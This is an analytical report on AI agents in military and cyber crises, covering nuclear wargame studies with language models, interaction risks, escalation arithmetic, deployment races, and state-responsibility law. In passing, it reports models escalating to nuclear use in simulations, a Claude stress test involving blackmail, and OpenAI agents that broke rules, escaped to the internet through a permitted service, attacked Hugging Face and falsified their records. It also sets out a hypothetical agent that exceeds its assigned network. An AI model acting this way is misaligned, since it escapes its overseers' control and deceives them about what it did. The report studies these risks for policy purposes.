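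GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. When it played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, including the survival of the government, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes.

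### How much of this comes from the rules

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option they chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of moves. Payne finds this alarming and suspects the cause is either the models' training or a belief that every concession ruins a reputation.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation, because they gave a player trying to win little reason to concede anything, whatever its training. On each turn, the side with the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see the values of the moves, but they saw what happened after each turn. Threats against cities also had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Nuclear war destroyed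 armies, but the rules did not count dead civilians.

The scenario texts pushed in the same direction. One told both leaders that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in that scenario. Even some of the "personalities" that Payne describes may come from the script. One leader's briefing gives his decision style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, which the study calls "The Madman", repeated that phrase when explaining its unpredictability, and Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played this leader. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive habits whichever side they played. This is a good answer to doubts about the differences between models, but it doesn't explain the high level of escalation overall.

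*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test that supports the criticism. Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

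League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether goals or free moves account for the difference from earlier studies. Their results favour goals as the explanation, since the moves were free in all three versions. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the type of move separately. That would be cheap and would do more to identify the cause than another tournament between new models.

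A rival explanation is that models learned to escalate from their training data. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), two specialists in nuclear strategy and wargaming point out that the classic texts deal mostly with threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but models trained on that literature still found ways out of the crisis in the first two Livermore tests. Models may learn arguments for escalation from the literature, but whether they use them may depend on their goal.

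It is also unclear how the models interpret these exercises. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. But a nation called "Purple" clearly suggests one, and newer models often detect tests. A model that treats a crisis as fiction may write the dramatic ending that fiction usually has, or it may just repeat history. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened in the game.

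### Comparisons with human players

Without a human comparison group, a simulation can't show whether a model is more aggressive than the officials it would advise. Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but they didn't test human players in their own game.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared the decisions of 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with responses simulated by language models. It found considerable agreement but also significant differences. Payne describes the study as having found models significantly more aggressive than people, a starker reading than the paper's own summary.

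*Artificial Instinct*, a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, found the opposite in a simulated conflict in the Taiwan Strait. The human players kept escalating and signalling readiness to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the conflict. The report still concludes that the AI is too unreliable to use in such decisions without much more testing. The two studies used different scenarios and methods, so neither result refutes the other, but together they count against any general claim that machines are more warlike than people.

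People may also behave differently when they know that their rival uses AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* examined this in crisis games in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied how much the players knew about the other side's use of AI. Games between models cannot test this. As Panda and Reddie argue, such games are evidence about models, and humans would still, for now, make most of the decisions in a real nuclear crisis.

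### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario of the eight-nation game to see whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They ran each version ten times on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They kept the same list of 27 actions and used the same model with the original instructions for comparison.

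Elbaum and Panter asked the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted, which lowered the average escalation score by 57%. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered the score by 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%. They also reduced the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to almost 0. This lowered the score by 48%.

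With the de-escalation instruction, there were no nuclear attacks. They had already been rare without it, at 0.08 per nation per run, or about six across all ten runs. The nations still escalated over the 14 days, though to a lower level.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence for this is weak because they tested only one small model in one game. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives, so an adviser that never recommends force would score well too. Their result is also worrying, because if fewer than 50 added words can make a model so much calmer, an impatient commander could probably make it more aggressive with as few.

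Models' recommendations also vary by country. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that all eight models it tested recommended more escalation to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia. An American planner could therefore get forceful advice for Washington and too mild a forecast of Beijing's actions from the same model.

### Advisers, agents with authority and nuclear command

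The experiments support testing models used as advisers more than banning them. A model's advice can change with the country, the deadline, the goal and the wording of a request, so a good result in one configuration is weak evidence about another. A headquarters that wants to use a model should test that exact version with its own instructions, including under time pressure, and should require it to offer at least one option that involves a concession. Staff can then compare the forceful proposals with an option the model might not have suggested unprompted.

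Authority to act makes rare errors much more serious. GPT-3.5's rate of 0.21% means about one nuclear attack in every 480 actions if nobody reviews them. If the model were only an adviser and human reviewers stopped 19 out of 20 such proposals, the rate would fall to about one in 9,500. Current models may do far better or worse, but nobody can show from a few dozen games that an event this rare will not happen. Tests can also mislead, since GPT-5.2 would have looked like the safest of the three models in an evaluation without deadlines. The experiments are weak evidence of how often an agent would escalate in a real crisis, but nobody can yet show that the rate is low, and that is reason enough not to give an agent authority to use force.

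Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear operations are a low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although some work continues, for example on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. They welcome China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. But there is some temptation to automate. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control.

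The agreement also doesn't cover the job Petrov did in 1983, which was to assess a warning and pass his assessment to the people who advised the leadership. If an agent took over that job, a human would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both governments could say that they were keeping their word. But the leader would have only a few minutes to judge an alarm that no person had questioned. To prevent this, governments would have to promise that a person will also assess any warning of attack, using at least one source of data that the agent has not already interpreted.

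## Risks from interacting agents and competing states

A government's promise about its own agents doesn't cover what happens when they interact with another government's. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue that agents that behave well alone may still cause harm together, a problem called interaction risk. In the same way, two sentries ordered to return fire can both follow their orders and still end up in a gunfight if one mistakes a car backfiring for a shot.

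The SIPRI researchers also see a gap in testing. Each AI company evaluates mostly its own models, and no framework requires or helps rival companies to test theirs together. An agent could therefore pass every test and still fail when it first interacts with a competitor's agent. The gap would be wider between armed forces, since no army will give an adversary access to its agents for joint testing.

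### How agents can fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by the agents' goals and what people want from the agents. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict means agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they could all have gained. Collusion means agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, now uses the same three categories.

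Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained versions failed in 2 of 40. The trained models miscoordinated because each had correctly learned a different country's rules. Allied armies that train their agents thoroughly in different national procedures could have the same problem.

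Overfishing is one example of conflict between agents. In one experiment, researchers had 15 language models manage shared resources, such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often took more too.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate collusion with German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to avoid undercutting each other. The evidence is indirect, though, because margins don't show how the algorithms set prices.

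SIPRI adds emergent behaviour, in which a group, such as an ant colony, does something its members don't do alone. In an experiment published in 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents, asked each to pick a name from a short list, and rewarded the pair if the names matched. The whole population settled on one name without central direction. Some populations also strongly favoured particular names even though the agents had shown no such preference individually, so tests of single agents would have missed the bias.

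The SIPRI researchers' other evidence for emergence is weaker. They cite a stress test in which Claude tried to blackmail company officials, but that was one agent misbehaving alone. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 are a better example of group behaviour outside a planned experiment. Even there, the risk didn't come only from interaction, because many of the agents were individually willing to break the rules.

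### The flash crash of 2010

The SIPRI researchers cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical precedent. Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis that day, and the main American share indices had fallen by more than 4%. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. A joint report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time" (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010).

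High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, but they avoid holding large positions and soon started selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them in three minutes. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

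The selling program counted all of this as trading volume. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the extra volume made the program sell faster. As an invented example, if genuine investors buy 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass 20,000 contracts among themselves, it sells 2,700, although no new buyers have appeared. The SEC reports that the indices fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly.

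The turning point came at 2:45:28 p.m., when the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in E-Mini contracts for five seconds to prevent a chain of further sales at ever lower prices. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but no deals went through. According to IFM, an educational body for the futures industry, the pause came exactly as the contract reached its lowest price of the day. The trade association FIA reports that CFTC staff found the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal.

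The crash is an imperfect analogy for AI agents. The SIPRI researchers write that it cost about $1 trillion, but CNNMoney (2010) reports that the market soon regained much of that sum. The trading programs followed fixed rules that people had written, so the crash is a precedent for interaction risk but not for agentic risk. Some of the trading was also dishonest. Encyclopedia.pub notes that American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with 22 criminal counts in 2015. Just before the crash, he had placed thousands of orders that he planned to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but economists disagree about how much it contributed to the crash.

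The exchange could break the loop without knowing whose program was at fault, because every E-Mini trade passed through its computers and every trader had accepted its rules. Afterwards, the stock exchanges could also agree on wider pauses. The chair of the SEC described a proposal to stop trading in any S&P 500 share on all markets for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% in five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well, though it might be too short after major news.

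Rival states have no shared exchange, so their agents would meet on networks that belong to many companies in many countries, and nobody has the authority to stop both sides at once. A government that stops its own agents may have only the other government's word that it has done the same. Traders lost little by waiting on the exchange, because nobody else could trade either. But if one state stops its agents while a rival's agents keep working inside the first state's networks, the first state is at a disadvantage.

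### A worked example with two cyber agents

The SIPRI researchers imagine one state's attacking agent and another's defending agent each learning that aggression works best, until both are conducting cyberattacks with real-world consequences. Most language-model agents don't update their model while in use, so they would be more likely to learn this in training. But escalation can also start without any learning, if each agent responds to the other's last move a little more forcefully.

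In a hypothetical case, state A's agent disables 10 computers in state B by mistake. B's agent retaliates, then A's does, and so on. Each reply disables r times as many computers as the move before it, where r is the response factor, so the nth reply disables 10 × rⁿ computers.

| Computers disabled by | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10th reply | 3.5 | 10 | 26 |
| The 25th reply | 0.7 | 10 | 108 |
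| The 50th reply | 0.05 | 10 | 1,174 |

If the agents reply once a minute, the 50th reply comes in less than an hour. If the factor is below 1, the exchange dies out, but it can still do a lot of damage first. At 0.9, the moves disable a total of 100 computers (10 ÷ (1 − 0.9)), ten times as many as the original mistake.

Escalation can occur even if neither government wants it. If both order strictly proportionate replies, but each agent overestimates the damage to its own side by 10%, each reply will be 1.1 times as large as the one before.

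When the two sides have different factors, the exchange escalates only if the product of those factors is greater than 1. If A responds with 1.3 times the force it received and B with 0.7 times, each full round multiplies the force by 0.91, so the exchange gradually subsides. One restrained state can therefore end a spiral, but only by repeatedly accepting more damage than it inflicts, which few leaders could justify at home.

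In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed a biology textbook to about $24 million on Amazon by reacting to each other's prices (Hammond et al.). The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, while the other charged about 1.27 times as much as the first. Although the first program slightly undercut the second, each round of repricing still multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book reaches $24 million in about 52 rounds.

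A human pause helps only if people use it, for example to discover that the first intrusion was a mistake or to call the other government. Otherwise, if officials take 12 hours to approve each reply, the 50th reply comes after 25 days instead of 50 minutes, but it is just as large.

Suppose instead that the agents act freely at a factor of 1.1, and officials periodically step in to halve the force. Whether the exchange dies out then depends on how often they step in. If they do so every ten replies, the force grows to 2.59 times its starting level before they halve it. That leaves it at 1.3 times the starting level, so the exchange keeps growing. If they step in every five replies, the force grows to only 1.61 times its starting level. Halving it then leaves 0.81 of the starting level, and the exchange dies out.

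The factor by which each side scales its response to the other's last move varies in real exchanges, since attackers run out of ways in and leaders change their minds. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found that cyber operations between rival states had rarely escalated, which suggests that people have mostly kept the factor below 1. Nobody has measured it for agents. When a single model played every side in simulated crises, it tended to escalate, but those games did not isolate this factor.

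### Why states may deploy before testing is complete

A government could test its agents for a dangerous response factor before deploying them, but its rival may deploy sooner. Rickli and Knappe describe agentic AI as developing amid commercial and military races to adopt it. The resulting pressure to deploy early is a structural risk.

The payoffs in this table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

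| | B finishes testing | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes testing** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by deploying early, getting 4 instead of 3 if B waits and 2 instead of 1 if B also deploys early. The same is true for B. Both therefore deploy early and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

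The payoffs in the table depend on an untested agent being useful to its owner. The SIPRI researchers cite experts who warn that agents built on language models are highly vulnerable to attack, so an enemy might turn such an agent against the state that deployed it. If these failures reduce an early deployer's payoff by 2 points on average, deploying early brings only 2 points when the rival is still testing and 0 when the rival has also deployed early. Finishing the tests brings 3 and 1, so it is better in both cases. With these payoffs, deploying early stops being worthwhile once the expected loss from failure exceeds 1 point. A 25% chance of losing 5 points would be enough.

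This argument is strong for agents with access to a state's own networks, supplies or weapons, but weaker when someone else bears the harm, for example if an attacking agent spreads to hospitals in a neutral country. It also depends on leaders knowing how unreliable their agents are, which they would learn mainly from the tests they are tempted to skip.

Fear of falling behind can restart the race even when failures do serious harm. Suppose a state that is still testing when its rival deploys gets −2 instead of 1, because falling behind might lose it a war. If failures still subtract 2 points, each state does best by testing when the other tests (3 instead of 2) and by deploying early when the other deploys early (0 instead of −2), so each will do what it expects the other to do. Credible information about a rival's testing would therefore help a great deal here, though it would make no difference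 in the original prisoner's dilemma.

It isn't clear which of these games governments are playing. The Pentagon quickly adopted agents for paperwork, where failures do little harm, but has kept people checking them on the Army's live networks. That fits the view that the harm a failure could cause restrains early adopters, though the evidence covers one country for less than a year.

### Do agents favour attack or defence?

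How much a state fears falling behind depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easily an attacker can overcome a defender who spends a similar amount. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attackers have the advantage, especially if preparations for attack and defence look alike. They do look alike with software that searches for flaws. It is less clear whether AI agents help attackers or defenders more.

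Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment by both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. To see how this could happen, suppose a network has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find a share p of them. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it, the attacker is left with 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. That is 9 flaws when both sides find 10%, 25 when both find 50%, and 9 again when both find 90%.

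On these assumptions, better agents would make networks less safe at first and then safer. The most doubtful assumption is that repairs will be timely. Operators of power stations and weapons often can't install an update for months, so the dangerous period could last much longer for them than for a company that updates its website every day.

The balance between attack and defence may also differ from cyberspace to the battlefield. Kempkey and colleagues write that the war in Ukraine arguably shows technologies that favour defence, but that future AI-enabled weapons could shift the balance towards attack. They also see such wars as testing grounds, because the great powers may speed up their own programmes when a weapon works in a smaller conflict.

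### Smaller wars and badly controlled systems

Kempkey and colleagues object that research on AI and war deals almost entirely with great powers. Their August 2026 study covers other kinds of conflict, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states or armed groups. They examine the common assumption that these conflicts matter far less for catastrophic risk than a war between great powers, and consider whether the two are instead within a factor of ten of each other.

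The expected harm from loss of control depends on the chance that someone deploys a misaligned system and on how much damage it does once deployed. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars could increase both. They give no figures, but if a war doubled the chance and tripled the damage, the expected harm would be six times as high.

A government that is losing a war could be more likely to deploy an unsafe AI system because it may not have the time and money to make it safe. The system could also do more damage in a long war, because long wars weaken the state. If officials have fled or joined the army, AI systems may take over some of their work in intelligence and administration. A misaligned system would then have more information and authority, and fewer people would be checking it. Wars with many parties would also bring together agents from different makers, which could fail in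 ways that no one could trace to a single system.

Kempkey and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument. Armies at war may prefer weapons they already trust, because a failure could be disastrous. Making systems safe may reduce their performance only slightly. AI could also strengthen a weak administration, for instance by keeping better records, and satellite images might make conflict zones easier to observe. Kempkey and colleagues don't try to predict when smaller states and armed groups will get the very capable systems that the argument depends on.

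The evidence for this part of the study is thin, and Kempkey and colleagues don't attempt even rough estimates. Their other two claims, that smaller wars make great-power war and catastrophic terrorism more likely, are better supported. Even for those claims, words such as "likely" express confidence that a risk will rise but don't indicate the size of the increase.

The history of proxy wars shows how hard these risks are to estimate. None of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful crisis management, which relied on having hours to decide and on communication channels the two sides had built over decades. They doubt that these safeguards will work as well once AI speeds up decisions. The record fits their view but doesn't prove it. If 50 proxy wars had each carried an independent 2% risk of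 a superpower war, there would still have been about a 36% chance of avoiding one (0.98^50). The record would also fit a risk close to zero.

The study doesn't estimate the risk from great-power war, so it can't show that the two risks are within a factor of ten, and Kempkey and colleagues don't claim that it does. It is also uncertain how much pressure smaller wars would add to what already exists, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran badly monitored tests even in peacetime, with plenty of money and skilled staff.

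The biggest effect of a war would probably be to make it harder to stop a system that has gone wrong. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its computers. In a civil war with several foreign backers, a system might be running in territory that no government fully controls. Outsiders might blame the failure on one of the armed groups. Even if they identified the cause, they might find no one with both the legal authority and the safe access needed to switch the system off.

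## Attribution and state responsibility for what an agent does

Before a government can demand that someone switch off a dangerous system, it has to find out whose system it is. It must establish which system acted, who directed it, and who is legally responsible, and answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Australia, for example, knows that an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal, but a taskforce is still examining whether anyone broke the law.

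Lawyers also sort attribution by its purpose. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European experts, describes three types. Technical attribution uses forensic evidence to establish an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a public statement that someone was responsible, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution treats conduct as the act of a state. A government can accuse a rival without publishing its evidence, but the accusation alone gives it no right to respond with measures that would otherwise be illegal.

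### How agents complicate attribution

Investigators usually trace an action to an account and then to the account's owner. An agent can log in once and then take thousands of actions across several services, some through other agents it manages. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Analysts also recognise hacking groups by habits such as working hours and favourite tools, but agents work at any hour, and rival states that use the same model may leave similar traces.

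Even when investigators know which agent acted, they may not know who directed it. Its behaviour can reflect its owner's goal, its own choice of steps and any text it read while working, including text that an attacker planted. Tang and Saadé (2026) warn in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that investigators who attribute such behaviour to a single actor may blame the wrong party. The victim often has the least evidence. Anthropic could reconstruct the GTG-1002 campaign because the attackers used its service, while the targets had only traces in their own networks.

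The legal question is harder too, because the developer, the organisation that deployed the agent, its client and anyone who manipulated it may all have contributed to the harm.

Agents could also help investigators, for example by comparing logs from many networks. But attackers could plant false clues for these agents to find. Tang and Saadé also note that automated attribution methods remain largely untested on campaigns that agents run.

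### The law of state responsibility

The main rules are in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding customary law. A state is responsible when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

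| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | If they go beyond their instructions | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as a military cyber command | The state still answers, under Article 7 | An army unit's agent leaves its assigned network |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise public authority | The state still answers, under Article 7 | A firm with a legal mandate for national cyber defence runs the agent |
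| 8 | Private people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control | The state generally does not answer | A ministry secretly hires hackers who use an agent |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | The state answers for whatever it adopts | A government claims a private agent's intrusion as its own operation |

These rules don't mention machines. In its commentary, the International Law Commission writes that an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being or group. But people decide to launch an agent, give it access and leave it running. Under Article 7, a state is also responsible if an officer uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without authorisation. It would be odd if the state could escape responsibility because the officer's software, rather than the officer, had exceeded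 its instructions.

This is an argument by analogy, and no international court seems to have ruled on it. *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones*, a 2026 article in *Agenda Internacional*, suggests examining a system's whole life, from design to use. That would help when nobody chose the harmful step but someone made a careless decision earlier.

Article 8 is harder to apply. Most courts and scholars require "effective control", a test the International Court of Justice set out in a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The state must control the specific operation throughout and be able to stop it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", which requires only that the state support an organised armed group and help plan its activities. Chen and colleagues report arguments that the looser test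 suits cyber operations better, but consider it premature to call it the law. Under effective control, the use of agents helps the state avoid responsibility, because if a hired hacker doesn't choose which networks an agent enters, the government that hired the hacker can hardly have controlled that choice.

### The disputed duty of due diligence

A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm it did not cause. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel badly damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about the mines and warned nobody. Britain did not have to prove who had laid the mines.

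States disagree about whether a general duty of this kind, known as due diligence, binds them in cyberspace. The Netherlands and Japan say it does, while the United States and Britain see too little state practice to establish one. Schmid and Erceiş compared national statements and argue that attributing omissions is far more straightforward than states seem to realise. The failure to act is the government's own, so the victim does not have to prove that the government sent the agent.

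The victim would still have to show what officials knew and could reasonably have done. On this view, the United States could have been responsible for the Medicare intrusion only if its officials knew or should have known about the agent in time to act.

### A contractor's agent in an early-warning network

Suppose State A hires a security firm to test its air defence network. The firm tells an agent to find every route an intruder could take. The agent discovers a maintenance account belonging to a company that supplies satellite equipment to both A and its rival, State B. It uses the account to enter B's missile-warning network, maps it, and interrupts one sensor's data for 90 seconds to check that the access works.

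B's officers see an intruder from A's territory in the system that would warn them of a nuclear attack. Someone planning a first strike would want to blind that system, so the officers have reason to suspect that one is being planned. How strongly they should suspect it depends on how often such intrusions have harmless causes.

Suppose B had put the chance that A was preparing an attack at 1%, and expects a state preparing one to intrude like this half the time. If a state with no such plans would do so only 0.1% of the time, B's estimate should rise to 83%:

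(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

If stray agents raise the 0.1% to 2%, the same calculation gives only 20%. B might still put its missiles on alert at 20%, but it would have more reason to call A first.

The legal answer depends partly on the firm's contract. Chen and colleagues mention private firms hired for national cyber defence as possible Article 5 bodies. But the International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. A could argue that testing a network is more like selling tickets, since banks buy security tests too.

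If the test involved public authority, A is responsible for the intrusion even though the agent exceeded its task. If it didn't, B has to rely on Article 8, and the intrusion is probably not attributable to A because A had only told the firm to test A's own network. B could still object to the conduct of A's officials, who approved the test without making sure the agent would stay inside A's network.

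B must also show a breach. International law doesn't generally prohibit spying, and states disagree about whether merely entering a foreign network violates sovereignty. B has a better case over the interruption of the sensor. A could not plead force majeure (an irresistible or unforeseen event), because that defence excludes situations that A's own conduct contributed to and risks that A accepted.

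| B's possible response | What B has to establish | How well it fits this case |
|---|---|---|
| Close the account and isolate the sensor | Nothing about who acted | Well, and B can do it immediately |
| Protest, expel diplomats or take other lawful but unfriendly steps | No legal attribution | Well, though a false accusation could worsen the crisis |
| Take countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal, to obtain an end to the conduct or reparation | A wrongful act attributable to A | Poorly while attribution is uncertain, since B answers for its own mistakes |
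| Plead necessity, for example to justify disabling the agent's server in A | A grave and imminent peril that B can avert in no other way | Poorly if closing the account is enough |
| Use force in self-defence | An armed attack, or on some views an imminent one | Very poorly, since a 90-second interruption falls well short |

*Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines whether a state could lawfully automate such measures. Software can detect an intrusion within milliseconds, but network traffic doesn't show whether a contractor was exercising public authority. B could automate the isolation of its own sensor with little legal risk, but a person should decide on any action that affects A's systems.

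### A private developer, a stolen agent and an explicit prohibition

If the firm were a private developer testing its own product, with no government client, the intrusion would look the same from inside B's network and B might be just as alarmed at first, but the conduct would not be attributable to A. A would have to act only if due diligence is binding and its officials knew or should have known about the intrusion. A could become responsible later by adopting the intrusion as its own, though approval alone would not be enough. Chen and colleagues also report a suggestion that a government might adopt an operation by using its cyber forces to shield it.

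Suppose instead that hackers from a third state had stolen the contractor's agent and sent it into B's network. The forensic evidence would still point to A's contractor, but because of the theft, the intrusion would no longer be legally attributable to A. A might at most be responsible for failing to warn B once it knew. Such thefts are plausible, since a badly configured database on Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens that programs use to prove their identity. This variation is the most dangerous, because the third state may want A and B to fight.

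An explicit ban on the agent leaving A's network would give A only limited protection. If the firm exercised public authority, A would still be responsible, because Article 7 covers acts against instructions. Under Article 8, the ban would strengthen A's defence. It would also be some evidence of care, but weak evidence if no technical controls enforced it. B could not see the ban during the crisis and might suspect that A wrote it afterwards.

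### Do cyber norms presume human intent?

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a Balsillie Paper from Canada, argues that cyber norms assume human intent. It adds that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on that intent, so an automated defence that disrupts a neighbouring state's power grid falls into a grey zone.

This is mistaken as a claim about the general law of state responsibility. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, unless the obligation itself includes a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". Genocide requires intent, but many other breaches don't. Yazdinejad and colleagues' broader claim is also weakly supported, since its endnote cites a paper about Japan's science diplomacy.

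Their argument is stronger for the voluntary norms that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2015. Under these norms, states should not "knowingly" let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and should not conduct unlawful activity that "intentionally" damages critical infrastructure. If a state's agent damaged a foreign power station by mistake, the state would not clearly violate the infrastructure norm, but it might still have breached a binding obligation.

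*Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes a gradual shift from intent towards effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. This suits cases involving agents, because investigators can often establish what an agent did more easily than what anyone intended. The shift is smaller than it sounds, though, because the Commission had already rejected a general requirement of intent in 2001. Foreseeability may also become a stricter standard over time, since after the 2026 incidents few governments could plausibly claim not to have known that an agent might leave its assigned network.

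The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* likewise finds that the core legal issues are not new, but that autonomy makes unintended violations more likely. Intent still matters a great deal in a crisis, because one state will decide whether to raise its alert level based on what it thinks another is planning.

### Four proposals for controlling agents

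Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles for defensive agents in critical infrastructure, though they acknowledge that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual. The early-warning case is a harder test because the agent belongs to a rival rather than to a neighbouring grid operator.

Under bounded autonomy, the operator declares an "autonomy envelope" in advance, listing the permitted actions, the systems the agent must not alter, a time limit and a safe state to return to if something fails. A list of permitted networks would probably have stopped the contractor's agent at the maintenance account, but only if separate software enforced it. That software must be secure too, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting the one service they were allowed to use.

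Escalation thresholds determine when the agent must ask a person or switch to a mode with less authority. The operator sets limits in advance on the time taken, the system's confidence, the risk and the effect on outsiders, and crossing any one of them triggers escalation. A quick, low-risk action in which the system has 99% confidence would still need approval if its effect on a foreign network exceeded the limit. But it is difficult to recognise that the network is foreign, since the supplier's account might look like part of A's own system. Yazdinejad and colleagues also list deception both as an example of an automatic response and as a reason to escalate, so an operator wouldn't know which rule applied.

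Auditability requires protected records that let outsiders reconstruct each event, the agent's assessment and its action. Such records could show B that nobody in A had ordered the intrusion, but A may not want to share them if they reveal how it tests its air defences. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the records, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified theirs.

Cross-border coordination includes notifying neighbours, agreeing on common terms and setting up communication channels. This is realistic for two countries that share a power grid and both want to prevent blackouts. Rivals have much less reason to discuss their warning networks, and an attacker could send the same reassuring notice as a state that had made a mistake. A hotline would still give the affected state a chance to ask before reacting.

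Bounded autonomy is the most useful of the four because it can prevent the intrusion without B's cooperation or trust. Yazdinejad and colleagues give criteria for evaluating all of their proposals, such as how often a system escalates unnecessarily, but they don't set numerical limits or test the proposals on a working system.

### When a state says its agent acted unbidden

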